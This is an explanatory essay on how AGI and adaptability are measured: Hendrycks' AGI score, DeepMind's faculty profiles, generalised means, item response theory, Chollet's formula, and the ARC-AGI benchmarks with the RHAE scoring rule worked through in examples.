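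Hendrycks and colleagues define the tasks and intend the existing datasets as examples. They want testers to use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on a known set of questions, but it also means two careful graders can give the same system different totals.

The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the score of 57 is a poor estimate of how the best systems of late 2026 would do. In September 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman both suggested that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, without naming a test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's published results with many proposed tests of general intelligence and noted that some of the proposed dimensions had not been directly evaluated.

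With equal weights, the total score depends on how the abilities are divided into domains. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are all largely school subjects. If they were combined into one domain, GPT-5 would average 47 over the resulting eight domains. If the two long-term memory domains were combined instead, it would average 61 over nine. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90 and still be badly impaired by that lack, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

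### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties and do not combine the scores into a total. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to measure it separately.

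The protocol has three stages. First, testers run the system on many held-out tasks for each faculty, and an independent party checks both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, testers calculate the share of people the system beats on each faculty. If it beats 310 people out of 1,000 on memory, it is at the 31st percentile for memory, regardless of its results on other faculties. By this standard, a system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness.

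This would fix a problem with the AGI score, whose pass marks come from many exams and datasets. Burnell and colleagues say that earlier proposals, including Hendrycks and colleagues', lack robust comparisons with people. But the three profiles in their own paper describe hypothetical systems, because many of the tests don't exist yet.

To get more tests, DeepMind ran a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, in March and April 2026. Burnell and colleagues offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. *Turn Bench*, described in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, won a prize in the executive functions track, and *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry in that track.

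Turn Bench consists of simple games whose conditions often change halfway through. In one type, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. Then the goal changes, and the player may need a new plan. In one game, a Claude Haiku model wrote that starting the farm had been a "critical mistake" because it could no longer finish in time, but it kept building. In the other type, players discover which creatures beat which others, and in some versions the pattern reverses partway through. Qwen3-30B, a small model, found a good match-up on its third turn but spent so long checking the worse alternatives that the pattern reversed soon after it committed.

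The five people who tried the games found them easy. This is useful evidence that some models have trouble changing plans, but five people are far from the large, representative sample in DeepMind's protocol. Turn Bench's creator also acknowledges that it doesn't closely resemble real work and hasn't been shown to give stable results when the prompts change. To limit costs, the software awards an early win in the farm games once a model switches to the right strategy, so the score mostly measures the switch rather than whether the model can carry out the plan.

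Even a good test gives an uncertain score because AI systems can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. DeepMind released a separate benchmark for this problem in November 2026. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the benchmark's 544 prompts test whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time on each attempt has only a 60 per cent chance of being right ten times in a row.

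### How much a strength can make up for a weakness

A profile of ten numbers makes it hard to rank systems, so people tend to combine the numbers anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues use the ordinary (arithmetic) mean, which lets a high score in one domain make up for a low score in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this overstates how general a system is, and uses the generalised mean instead:

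M_*p* = ((1/*n*) × Σ *s_i*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s_i* is the score in domain *i*, *n* is the number of domains, and *p* controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. With *p* = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores. With *p* = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is *n* divided by the sum of 1/*s_i*. As *p* goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

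Suppose a system scores 0.9 on reasoning, 0.9 on knowledge and 0.1 on memory:

Arithmetic: (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.63

Geometric: (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.43

Harmonic: 3/(1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1) ≈ 0.25

A second system with 0.6 on all three abilities gets 0.6 under every rule, so it scores slightly lower than the first under the arithmetic mean and much higher under the other two.

The right rule depends on what the score is supposed to predict. If the scores are chances of success, and each job requires only one of the three abilities, with all three needed equally often, the uneven system will succeed on 63 per cent of jobs. If every job instead has three independent steps, one for each ability, it will succeed on only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8 per cent, while the even system will succeed on 22 per cent. The geometric mean ranks the two systems correctly in this second case. Real jobs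 are a mixture of these two kinds, and tools can sometimes replace a missing ability.

Fourati doesn't pick one value of *p*. He averages the result over all values from −1 to 1 and calls this the AUC, for the area under the curve. On this measure GPT-4 gets 7 and GPT-5 gets 24, compared with arithmetic means of 27 and 58. (Hendrycks and colleagues' current total for GPT-5 is 57.)

GPT-5's zero for memory storage accounts for most of its drop. Any zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks. With that floor, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 16. With a floor of 1 per cent, the same domain scores would give about 39. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would have an arithmetic mean of 90 but an AUC just under 40.

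Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 per cent on memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be only 3 points higher, but its AUC would be about 55 instead of 24. Some long-term memory might make that much difference, but the formula can't show that it would.

The penalties also depend on the level at which they apply. GPT-5 scores 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, but when Fourati takes a weighted geometric mean of that domain's five parts, the zero for adaptation lowers the result to 19 per cent. Dividing abilities more finely creates more chances for a zero, so a strict rule can make the same system score lower just because the tests are more detailed.

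As evidence for the AUC, Fourati points out that GPT-5's AUC score of 24 is close to its 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and that GPT-4's score of 7 is close to its 6 per cent on a hard reasoning benchmark. I don't find this persuasive, because percentages on different tests have no common unit, and harder puzzles would have lowered the scores without making the AUC any less valid. He also argues from human psychology that abilities depend on each other, but IQ tests usually add up their subtest scores. The choice of mean matters less for people because someone who does well on one subtest usually does fairly well on the others. It matters much more for a system that scores 10 out of 10 in mathematics and 0 in memory storage.

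### Item response theory and demand levels

All these means treat a percentage as if it measured ability directly, but 70 per cent on an easy test may show less ability than 40 per cent on a hard one. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions together. Burnell and colleagues suggest it as a better way to score each faculty. A common version uses the logistic formula:

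P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. A system one unit above the difficulty has a 73 per cent chance if *a* = 1 and an 88 per cent chance if *a* = 2. Software finds the values that best fit a table of which test-takers got which questions right.

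Suppose one system gets 70 per cent on questions of difficulty 0 and another gets 40 per cent on questions of difficulty 2, with *a* = 1 throughout. Solving the formula for ability gives *θ* = *b* + ln(P/(1 − P)). The first system's ability is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 and the second's is 2 + ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 1.6, so the second is stronger despite its lower percentage. To put the two tests on one scale, testers need some questions or test-takers in common.

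In the usual form of the theory, a question is hard if most test-takers got it wrong, so its difficulty depends on who took the test. The model doesn't explain why they got it wrong. It also assumes that a single ability underlies all the questions, though some versions include several.

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics for *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Each rates how much a question demands of one ability or area of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, attention or natural science, on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. A question that only requires looking up a date in a short text might get 0 for reasoning, while one that needs a long chain of deductions would get a high level. They had GPT-4o rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks and then tested 15 language models on them.

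A model's ability on a scale is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. A model that gets 95 per cent of questions right at reasoning level 2, 70 per cent at level 3 and 30 per cent at level 4 has a reasoning ability of about 3.5. Since the levels come from the rubrics, releasing a stronger model doesn't change the difficulty of old questions. The ratings can also show what a benchmark tests. Zhou and colleagues found that a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logic also requires specialised knowledge and metacognition.

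The researchers used the demand levels to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, puts the accuracy at about 88 per cent for models such as GPT-4o. High accuracy can be misleading, because always predicting success is also accurate for a model that rarely fails. But the method also outperformed other kinds of predictor, including on unfamiliar kinds of tasks. The AGI score has no such evidence of validity. The rubrics still reflect people's ideas about what makes a question demanding, and GPT-4o did the rating, so any demand that neither identified would be missing.

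### Is there one general factor across AI models?

People's scores on different cognitive tests nearly all correlate positively. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, *g*, and give each test a loading, which is its correlation with that factor. If the factor is the only thing two tests have in common, their correlation is the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72.

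Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in AI in *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2024). They analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. The scores correlated positively and fitted a strong general factor, plus a narrower one for knowledge and reading. Models with more parameters (adjustable numbers) tended to score higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. They left open whether the general factor represents intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has learned in training.

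Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives each model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and fits them with the same logistic formula as item response theory. The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary, so Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The index lets people compare models that weren't tested on the same benchmarks, as long as other results link them. However, its formula assumes that capability has a single dimension, so the index isn't evidence that it does. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch found a second dimension that separated models good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, notably Anthropic's, from models with the opposite pattern.

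A general factor across models could come from differences in training spending rather than from a general ability inside each model. Companies that spend more on training usually use bigger models, more data and better methods, which raises scores on almost everything. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ilić and Gignac and another paper for the finding that many AI capabilities correlate highly with the compute used in training. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, taller children tend to know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age.

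One can check for this by asking whether two scores still correlate among models with the same training compute. If two tests correlate *r* with each other and each correlates *c* with (the logarithm of) compute, the correlation that remains is:

(*r* − *c*²)/(1 − *c*²)

With *r* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.9, this is (0.8 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ −0.05, so compute would explain the whole connection. With *c* = 0.7, about 0.6 would remain, but even that could come from better training data, which compute figures don't capture. Many public models are variants of the same few originals, so 591 models are weaker evidence than 591 unrelated people would be.

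The general factor also leaves out abilities that every model lacks. If all the models score zero on long-term memory storage, their scores don't vary and so can't correlate with scores on other tests. Results from 12 text-based tests could fit a single factor almost perfectly even if every model in the sample lacked one of the ten CHC domains. For these reasons, I would treat the factor as a good way to predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on similar ones, but as weak evidence that models have something like human general intelligence.

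### Do human categories fit machines?

CHC theory describes how test scores vary among people, who all have similar brains and learn in broadly similar ways. A language model's abilities might divide differently. In that case, "working memory" might not be a single ability in a model, and a low score on one memory test would be weak evidence of how the model would do on another.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so human abilities are the natural basis for a test. They also test narrow abilities separately because a system's strengths can mask its weaknesses, a problem they call "capability contortions". For example, a model without lasting memory can reread a huge record of past conversations each time it answers. They say this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

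Burnell and colleagues take another approach to memory. They don't divide it into short-term and long-term memory, because those are mechanisms of the human brain. They ask only how much a system can keep track of, for how long and how accurately, and they would give full credit for rereading old conversations if it works as well as remembering them. The two frameworks could therefore rate the same system differently. I think Burnell and colleagues are right when the claim is about what a system can do, and the limits that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would still show up on a test that lasted several weeks.

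Burnell and colleagues accept that some human abilities may not matter for AI and that AI may have abilities missing from their list. For example, models already take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, which no human ability quite matches. Burnell and colleagues handle this case by requiring an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person reading it. They call the list a starting point and say that researchers still need to find out how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks.

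That relationship is the main thing missing from both frameworks. If a person does badly on a planning test, psychologists have decades of data on what else that person is likely to find difficult. Turn Bench points out that there is little comparable evidence for language models. If the test was fair, a low score still disproves the claim that a system can do everything a typical adult can, regardless of how the system's abilities are related. But using that score to predict that the system will fail at managing a project requires evidence that the two weaknesses go together in AI systems.

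## Measuring adaptability by learning efficiency on unfamiliar tasks

Adaptation is worth one point out of a hundred in Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a measure of intelligence should be based almost entirely on it. He proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains on new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

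François Chollet's main argument in "On the Measure of Intelligence" is that developers can make a program skilled at a task without making it intelligent, either by writing their own knowledge into it or by training it on more data. A program that looked up its chess moves in a big enough table of positions would play superbly, but it would be useless if someone changed how the knight moves. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game using abilities that also work elsewhere, so chess skill is some evidence of intelligence in a person, while in a machine it may only be evidence of the developers' effort.

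Chollet's formula therefore divides by what the system started with and what it was given. Leaving out some detail, one task contributes

weight × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and intelligence is the average contribution over all the tasks in question. Chollet also averages over the different courses of training that could produce the skill.

The three new quantities are all fractions of the information in the task's solution. The solution here is the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the fraction the system has before it starts learning. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning and didn't already have. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction that the shortest solution to the training examples doesn't contain. If the test only repeats the training examples, generalisation difficulty is zero, and the task adds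 nothing to the score however well the system does.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, so a test of skill alone would rate them equal. Both start with priors of 0.1, but the first needs experience of 0.15 and the second needs 0.4. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives an efficiency of 0.5/(0.1 + 0.15) = 2 for the first and 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1 for the second, so the first is twice as efficient on this task.

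Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence has the same problem. As a practical substitute, Chollet published a set of puzzles alongside the formula, called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now ARC-AGI-1).

The puzzles measure only one quantity in the formula, skill, as the share of puzzles a system solves. The designers try to control the other quantities instead of measuring them. They build puzzles that need only "core knowledge", such as the idea that objects persist and can collide, but they don't measure what else a system knows. They give every test-taker the same few examples of each puzzle, but one system may have trained on a million similar puzzles beforehand and another on none. They try to keep generalisation difficulty high by making the puzzles unlike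 each other.

### ARC-AGI-1 and 2

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. For example, every loose shape might fall to the bottom edge. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

The puzzles were hard for AI for five years. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the winner of the first competition in 2020 solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly even as companies made them much larger. In 2024, competitors reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, which means training a model further during the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, then made rapid progress. The foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, takes this as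 evidence that ARC-AGI-1 detected something other benchmarks missed.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its rules take more steps to work out, and people need about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24 per cent, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists the runner-up at 16.53 per cent. The best commercial model in December 2025, Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent, according to ARC Prize. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page.

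Some of this rise probably came from training that covered the puzzle format. ARC files store colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, but the model's reasoning still used the correct labels "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)".

This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had trained on ARC material. It doesn't show that anyone leaked the hidden puzzles, since the colour code is public, or how much the training raised the score. But a company could raise its score a great deal without a leak. As *ARC-AGI-3* describes, a company can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them and check the answers, and then train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these puzzles, a hidden one may look much like one the model has practised. The foundation believes something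 of this kind happened with both versions, perhaps unintentionally.

In Chollet's formula, such training increases experience and reduces generalisation difficulty, so the same score represents less intelligence. Limiting the training data gives much lower scores. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch on only ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. The model solved 44 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that the benchmark is still unsaturated as a test of data efficiency if one excludes language models and systems trained on large amounts of artificial data. That seems right, and it makes the amount of training data at least as informative as the score.

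The 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-2 was less strict about training data, but entrants had to run their systems without internet access and publish their code. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85 per cent needed for the grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25 per cent on the private puzzles. A model with only 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard.

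### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the controls include five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to try things, notice what changes, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The foundation calls these four abilities exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones.

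The games use the same kind of core knowledge as the puzzles. They contain no letters, numbers or pictures of things like keys, and no conventions such as green meaning "go". Each game also has to be new. The designers tried to avoid similarities to existing video games, and they considered two of their own games too alike if a single program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined. For example, if the separate programs were 400 and 600 lines long, a joint program of 500 lines or fewer would mean the games were too alike.

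This is a sensible, computable stand-in for the program lengths in Chollet's formula, but it only compares the games with each other. Generalisation difficulty depends on how much a game differs from what a particular system was trained on, and the designers can't see companies' training data.

The designers also checked that players couldn't win by luck. They let a program press buttons at random for up to a million steps and required that it never beat any level after the first. For smaller games, they could map every reachable state and calculate the exact chance of winning. Their limit was one win in 10,000 random attempts. They allowed more luck on tutorial levels, and random play beats the first level of ls20, a public game, once in 355 attempts.

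Passing this check doesn't rule out cleverer forms of trial and error. StochasticGoose, by the company Tufa Labs, won a preview competition in 2025 by training a small network to predict which actions would change the picture and then concentrating on those. It scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. The foundation describes both leading entries as searches that relied on happening upon a winning combination, which helps explain why it wanted a score that penalises wasted actions.

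Of the 135 games, 25 are public demonstrations. The foundation uses another 55, called "semi-private", to test commercial models over the internet, so there is a small risk that a company could record them. The last 55 are fully private and used for the competition. The private games are harder and deliberately different from the public ones, because experience with Gemini 3 had shown that hiding the test isn't enough if it resembles the public examples.

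Scores on the public games mean little for the same reason. The foundation released a program that gets 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a custom system, Tycho, that scored 100 per cent on the public games in July 2026 by building and testing a model of each game.

### How RHAE turns actions into a score

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). An action is any move the player submits to the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* does not count reasoning or tool use between moves as actions. The calculation has four steps.

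Each level has a human baseline, which is the median number of actions taken by the first-time players who completed it. If the number of these players is even, the baseline is the higher of the two middle values.

Second, each completed level gets a score of

(human baseline / AI's actions)²

with a maximum of 1.15. A level that the AI doesn't complete scores zero.

Third, the game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. It can't be higher than the completed levels' share of the total weight.

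Fourth, the final score is the plain average over all games.

Here is a game with five levels, one fewer than real games have, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Level | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
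| Total | | | | 15 | 5.5 |

The game score is 5.5/15, or 36.7 per cent. The AI completed four of the five levels, which limits the score to 10/15, or 66.7 per cent, but the score is already below that limit. The AI lost points for being slow on two levels and for failing level 5, which has the most weight. If it had finished level 5 in 80 actions, twice the baseline, it would have scored 6.75/15, or 45 per cent.

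The foundation's paper and documentation cap a level's score differently. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a score of up to 132.25 per cent, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 115 per cent. The documentation caps the score itself at 115 per cent, and the calculations here follow it. The difference matters only when an AI beats the human baseline. If the AI had finished level 3 in 10 actions instead of 20, its game score would be 39.7 per cent by the documentation and 43.1 per cent by the paper's formula.

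The rules also changed shortly after launch. At first, the baseline was the second-best human on each level, and no level could score above 100 per cent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the current rules to 14 April. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one unlucky early choice could put the old baseline out of reach, and that a player who beat the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100 per cent overall. If the second-best player took 20 actions on a level and the median player took 30, the change raised the level score of an AI that took 30 from 44 per cent to 100. Overall scores rose by only about half a percentage point.

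### From below 1 per cent to 100 per cent

When the benchmark launched, Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, at 0.50 per cent. Within eight months, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, though under different conditions.

ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses, defined in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so the model can keep using them. All scores in this table are for the semi-private games.

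| Date | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness inferred) |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-5.5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the GPT-6 Astra scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the later scores from Faisal. The first two models were tested before ARC Prize used the name "Standard", in a similarly minimal set-up that carried each reply over to the next turn.

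ARC Prize's own *Results* page gives one score per model without naming the harness. Its figures for GPT-6, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 match the Provider Adapter scores, so its 97.72 per cent for Fable 5.2 is probably a Provider Adapter score too. It also lists Anthropic's Opus 5 at 30.16 per cent in July, which could belong in either column.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, though the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in two months, which is still remarkable. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July how much the set-up matters. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to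 38.3 per cent when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. People still disagree about which harness is fair.

The 2026 competition ran from March to early November, with results released in December. Entrants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware, so they couldn't use models like GPT-6. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 per cent, as Faisal reports, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. At the first milestone, in the middle of the year, the company was using a fairly small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which wrote code to play the games. ARC Prize notes that hand-designed tools made the results worse, which surprised the team.

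*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which learns during a game by testing its guesses about the rules with short series of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files that it rereads later. It never adjusts the model's weights on the test games, so everything it learns about a game is stored in those files. It scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard, a score that isn't comparable with Tufa Labs' final score.

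It is hard to say how much of the overall rise reflects better adaptation. The private games differ from the public ones, so the models can't have memorised them. But a company could train on thousands of invented games in the same style, as companies could with the earlier puzzles. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it by testing only general-purpose models, but it can't inspect their training data. Chollet's formula would count this practice as experience, whereas RHAE leaves it out because it counts only what happens after the game starts.

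ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that the model is AGI. It said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

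### Does squaring distort the score?

When models were scoring below 1 per cent, critics blamed the scoring formula. In a shortform post, the blogger momom2 complains that it penalises anything worse than human performance "quadratically for no reason" and gives the hardest levels the most weight. The score is then informative only for systems close to the human level, and is almost a yes-or-no test of whether a system has reached it.

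*ARC-AGI-3* argues that scoring a model by the plain ratio of human actions to its own would be too generous. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person would get 50 per cent, which makes it hard to tell nearly human play from clumsy play. Squaring the ratio reduces this to 25 per cent. Squaring is also meant to discourage brute force. The benchmark stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, and a model that succeeds just before then gets 4 per cent instead of 20.

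ARC Prize says the formula was inspired by Success weighted by Path Length, a measure from robot navigation. That measure is a precedent for counting wasted steps, but it uses the plain ratio of the shortest path to the path taken, and ARC Prize added the squaring.

Squaring can change which system scores higher. Suppose system A completes all five levels of a game with twice the baseline number of actions, while system B matches the baseline on the first three levels and fails the other two. With squaring, A gets 25 per cent and B gets 6/15, or 40 per cent. With plain ratios, A gets 50 per cent and B still gets 40. Someone who wants to know what an AI can eventually learn would rank A first, because it completed the whole game, but someone who cares about how much trial and error it needs might reasonably prefer B. Squaring settles that disagreement in favour of efficiency, so it would help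 if ARC Prize also reported the share of levels completed.

However, failing the later levels explains the very low scores at launch better than squaring does. Suppose a system completes only the first level of every game, taking three times the baseline number of actions. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21, so it scores (1/3)²/21, or about 0.5 per cent, the same as Opus 4.6. Without squaring, it would still score only 1.6 per cent.

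The complaint about how the foundation presented the gap is stronger. It announced that humans could solve 100 per cent of the games while AI scored below 1 per cent, but these are different measures. The human figure means that at least two of roughly ten people completed each game. OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average human tester would get an RHAE score of 48 per cent on the public games, which is still far above the AI score.

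For the best models, squaring the ratios has since become nearly irrelevant. ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people do, whereas the designers had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people even after it could complete the games. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Nearly all its level ratios were therefore above 1, so squaring them makes little difference.

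The designers set the upper limits so that one lucky shortcut couldn't make up for failures elsewhere. The limits matter more now that GPT-6 has scored 99.95 per cent and GPT-6.2 has scored 100. A model that needed a tenth of the human number of actions would also score 100, so RHAE can show that a system has reached the human baseline but can't measure how far it has gone beyond it.

### Thinking between moves

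RHAE also doesn't account for computation, even when a system scores at human level. A system can think for any length of time before each move and simulate thousands of possible moves, internally or in code, without adding to its action count. Two systems with equal scores could differ a thousandfold in how much computation they used.

The designers argue that most benchmarks already consider computing costs, while action counts show how much experience a system needed. Actions can also be counted for both people and machines, unlike processor time. Counting them fits Chollet's formula well, because experience there means information from outside the system, and thinking harder about the same information doesn't add any. The foundation publishes the cost of each run next to the score.

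The defence doesn't cover everything the designers say, though. They list data, time, computation and risk as resources that an intelligent system should save, and describe action efficiency as a single measure of them all. It is a fair proxy for data and risk, since a player who makes fewer moves sees fewer states and has fewer chances to lose. But higher action efficiency can mean using more time and computation, because a system can often save moves by thinking longer.

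ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that extra thinking can raise the score. With the Standard harness, the model scored 17.5 per cent at the low reasoning setting, 38.6 at medium and 62.7 at the maximum, although it scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning switched off, more than at the low setting. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every setting. Extra thinking seems to have helped most when the model had to keep working things out again.

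The number of actions is an imprecise measure even of experience, because it combines the moves a player makes to discover the rules with the moves needed to carry out the solution. Suppose a level takes at least 30 moves for someone who already knows the rules, and the median person spends another 10 learning them. An AI that needs 20 exploratory moves takes 50 in all and scores (40/50)², or 64 per cent. If the solution took only 5 moves, the same exploration would give (15/25)², or 36 per cent. The AI needed twice as much exploration as the person in both cases, but it scores higher when the solution is longer. The foundation also records an estimate of the fewest moves a player who already knows each game would need. Subtracting that number from both the AI's count and the human baseline would give a more direct measure of how efficiently the AI learned.

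## Measuring transfer from old tasks to new ones

ARC-AGI-3 counts how many actions an AI needs to work out an unfamiliar game. It doesn't test whether learning one game makes the next one easier, which many people would also call adaptability. Researchers use "adaptability" for at least four different measurements.

| Measurement | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success on new tasks with no training | Average score on new tasks. The generalisation gap is the average score on training tasks minus this. | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
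| Speed of learning a new task | AUC, the average score over the learning period | 0.5 |
| Benefit from earlier tasks (forward transfer) | (AUC with prior learning − AUC from scratch) / (1 − AUC from scratch) | (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4 |
| Recovery when a familiar task changes | Score after the change / score before it | 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 |

AUC is the area under the learning curve, which plots the score (from 0 to 1) against training time, scaled so that the whole training period equals 1. A robot that fails every attempt in the first half of its training and succeeds every time after that has an AUC of 0.5.

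Transfer is the effect of earlier learning on how fast or well a system learns something else, and only the third formula isolates it. A system can do well on one measurement and badly on another. For example, a model with fixed weights and no memory may succeed on many new tasks but will never improve at them with practice.

### Unseen levels and two hours of Atari

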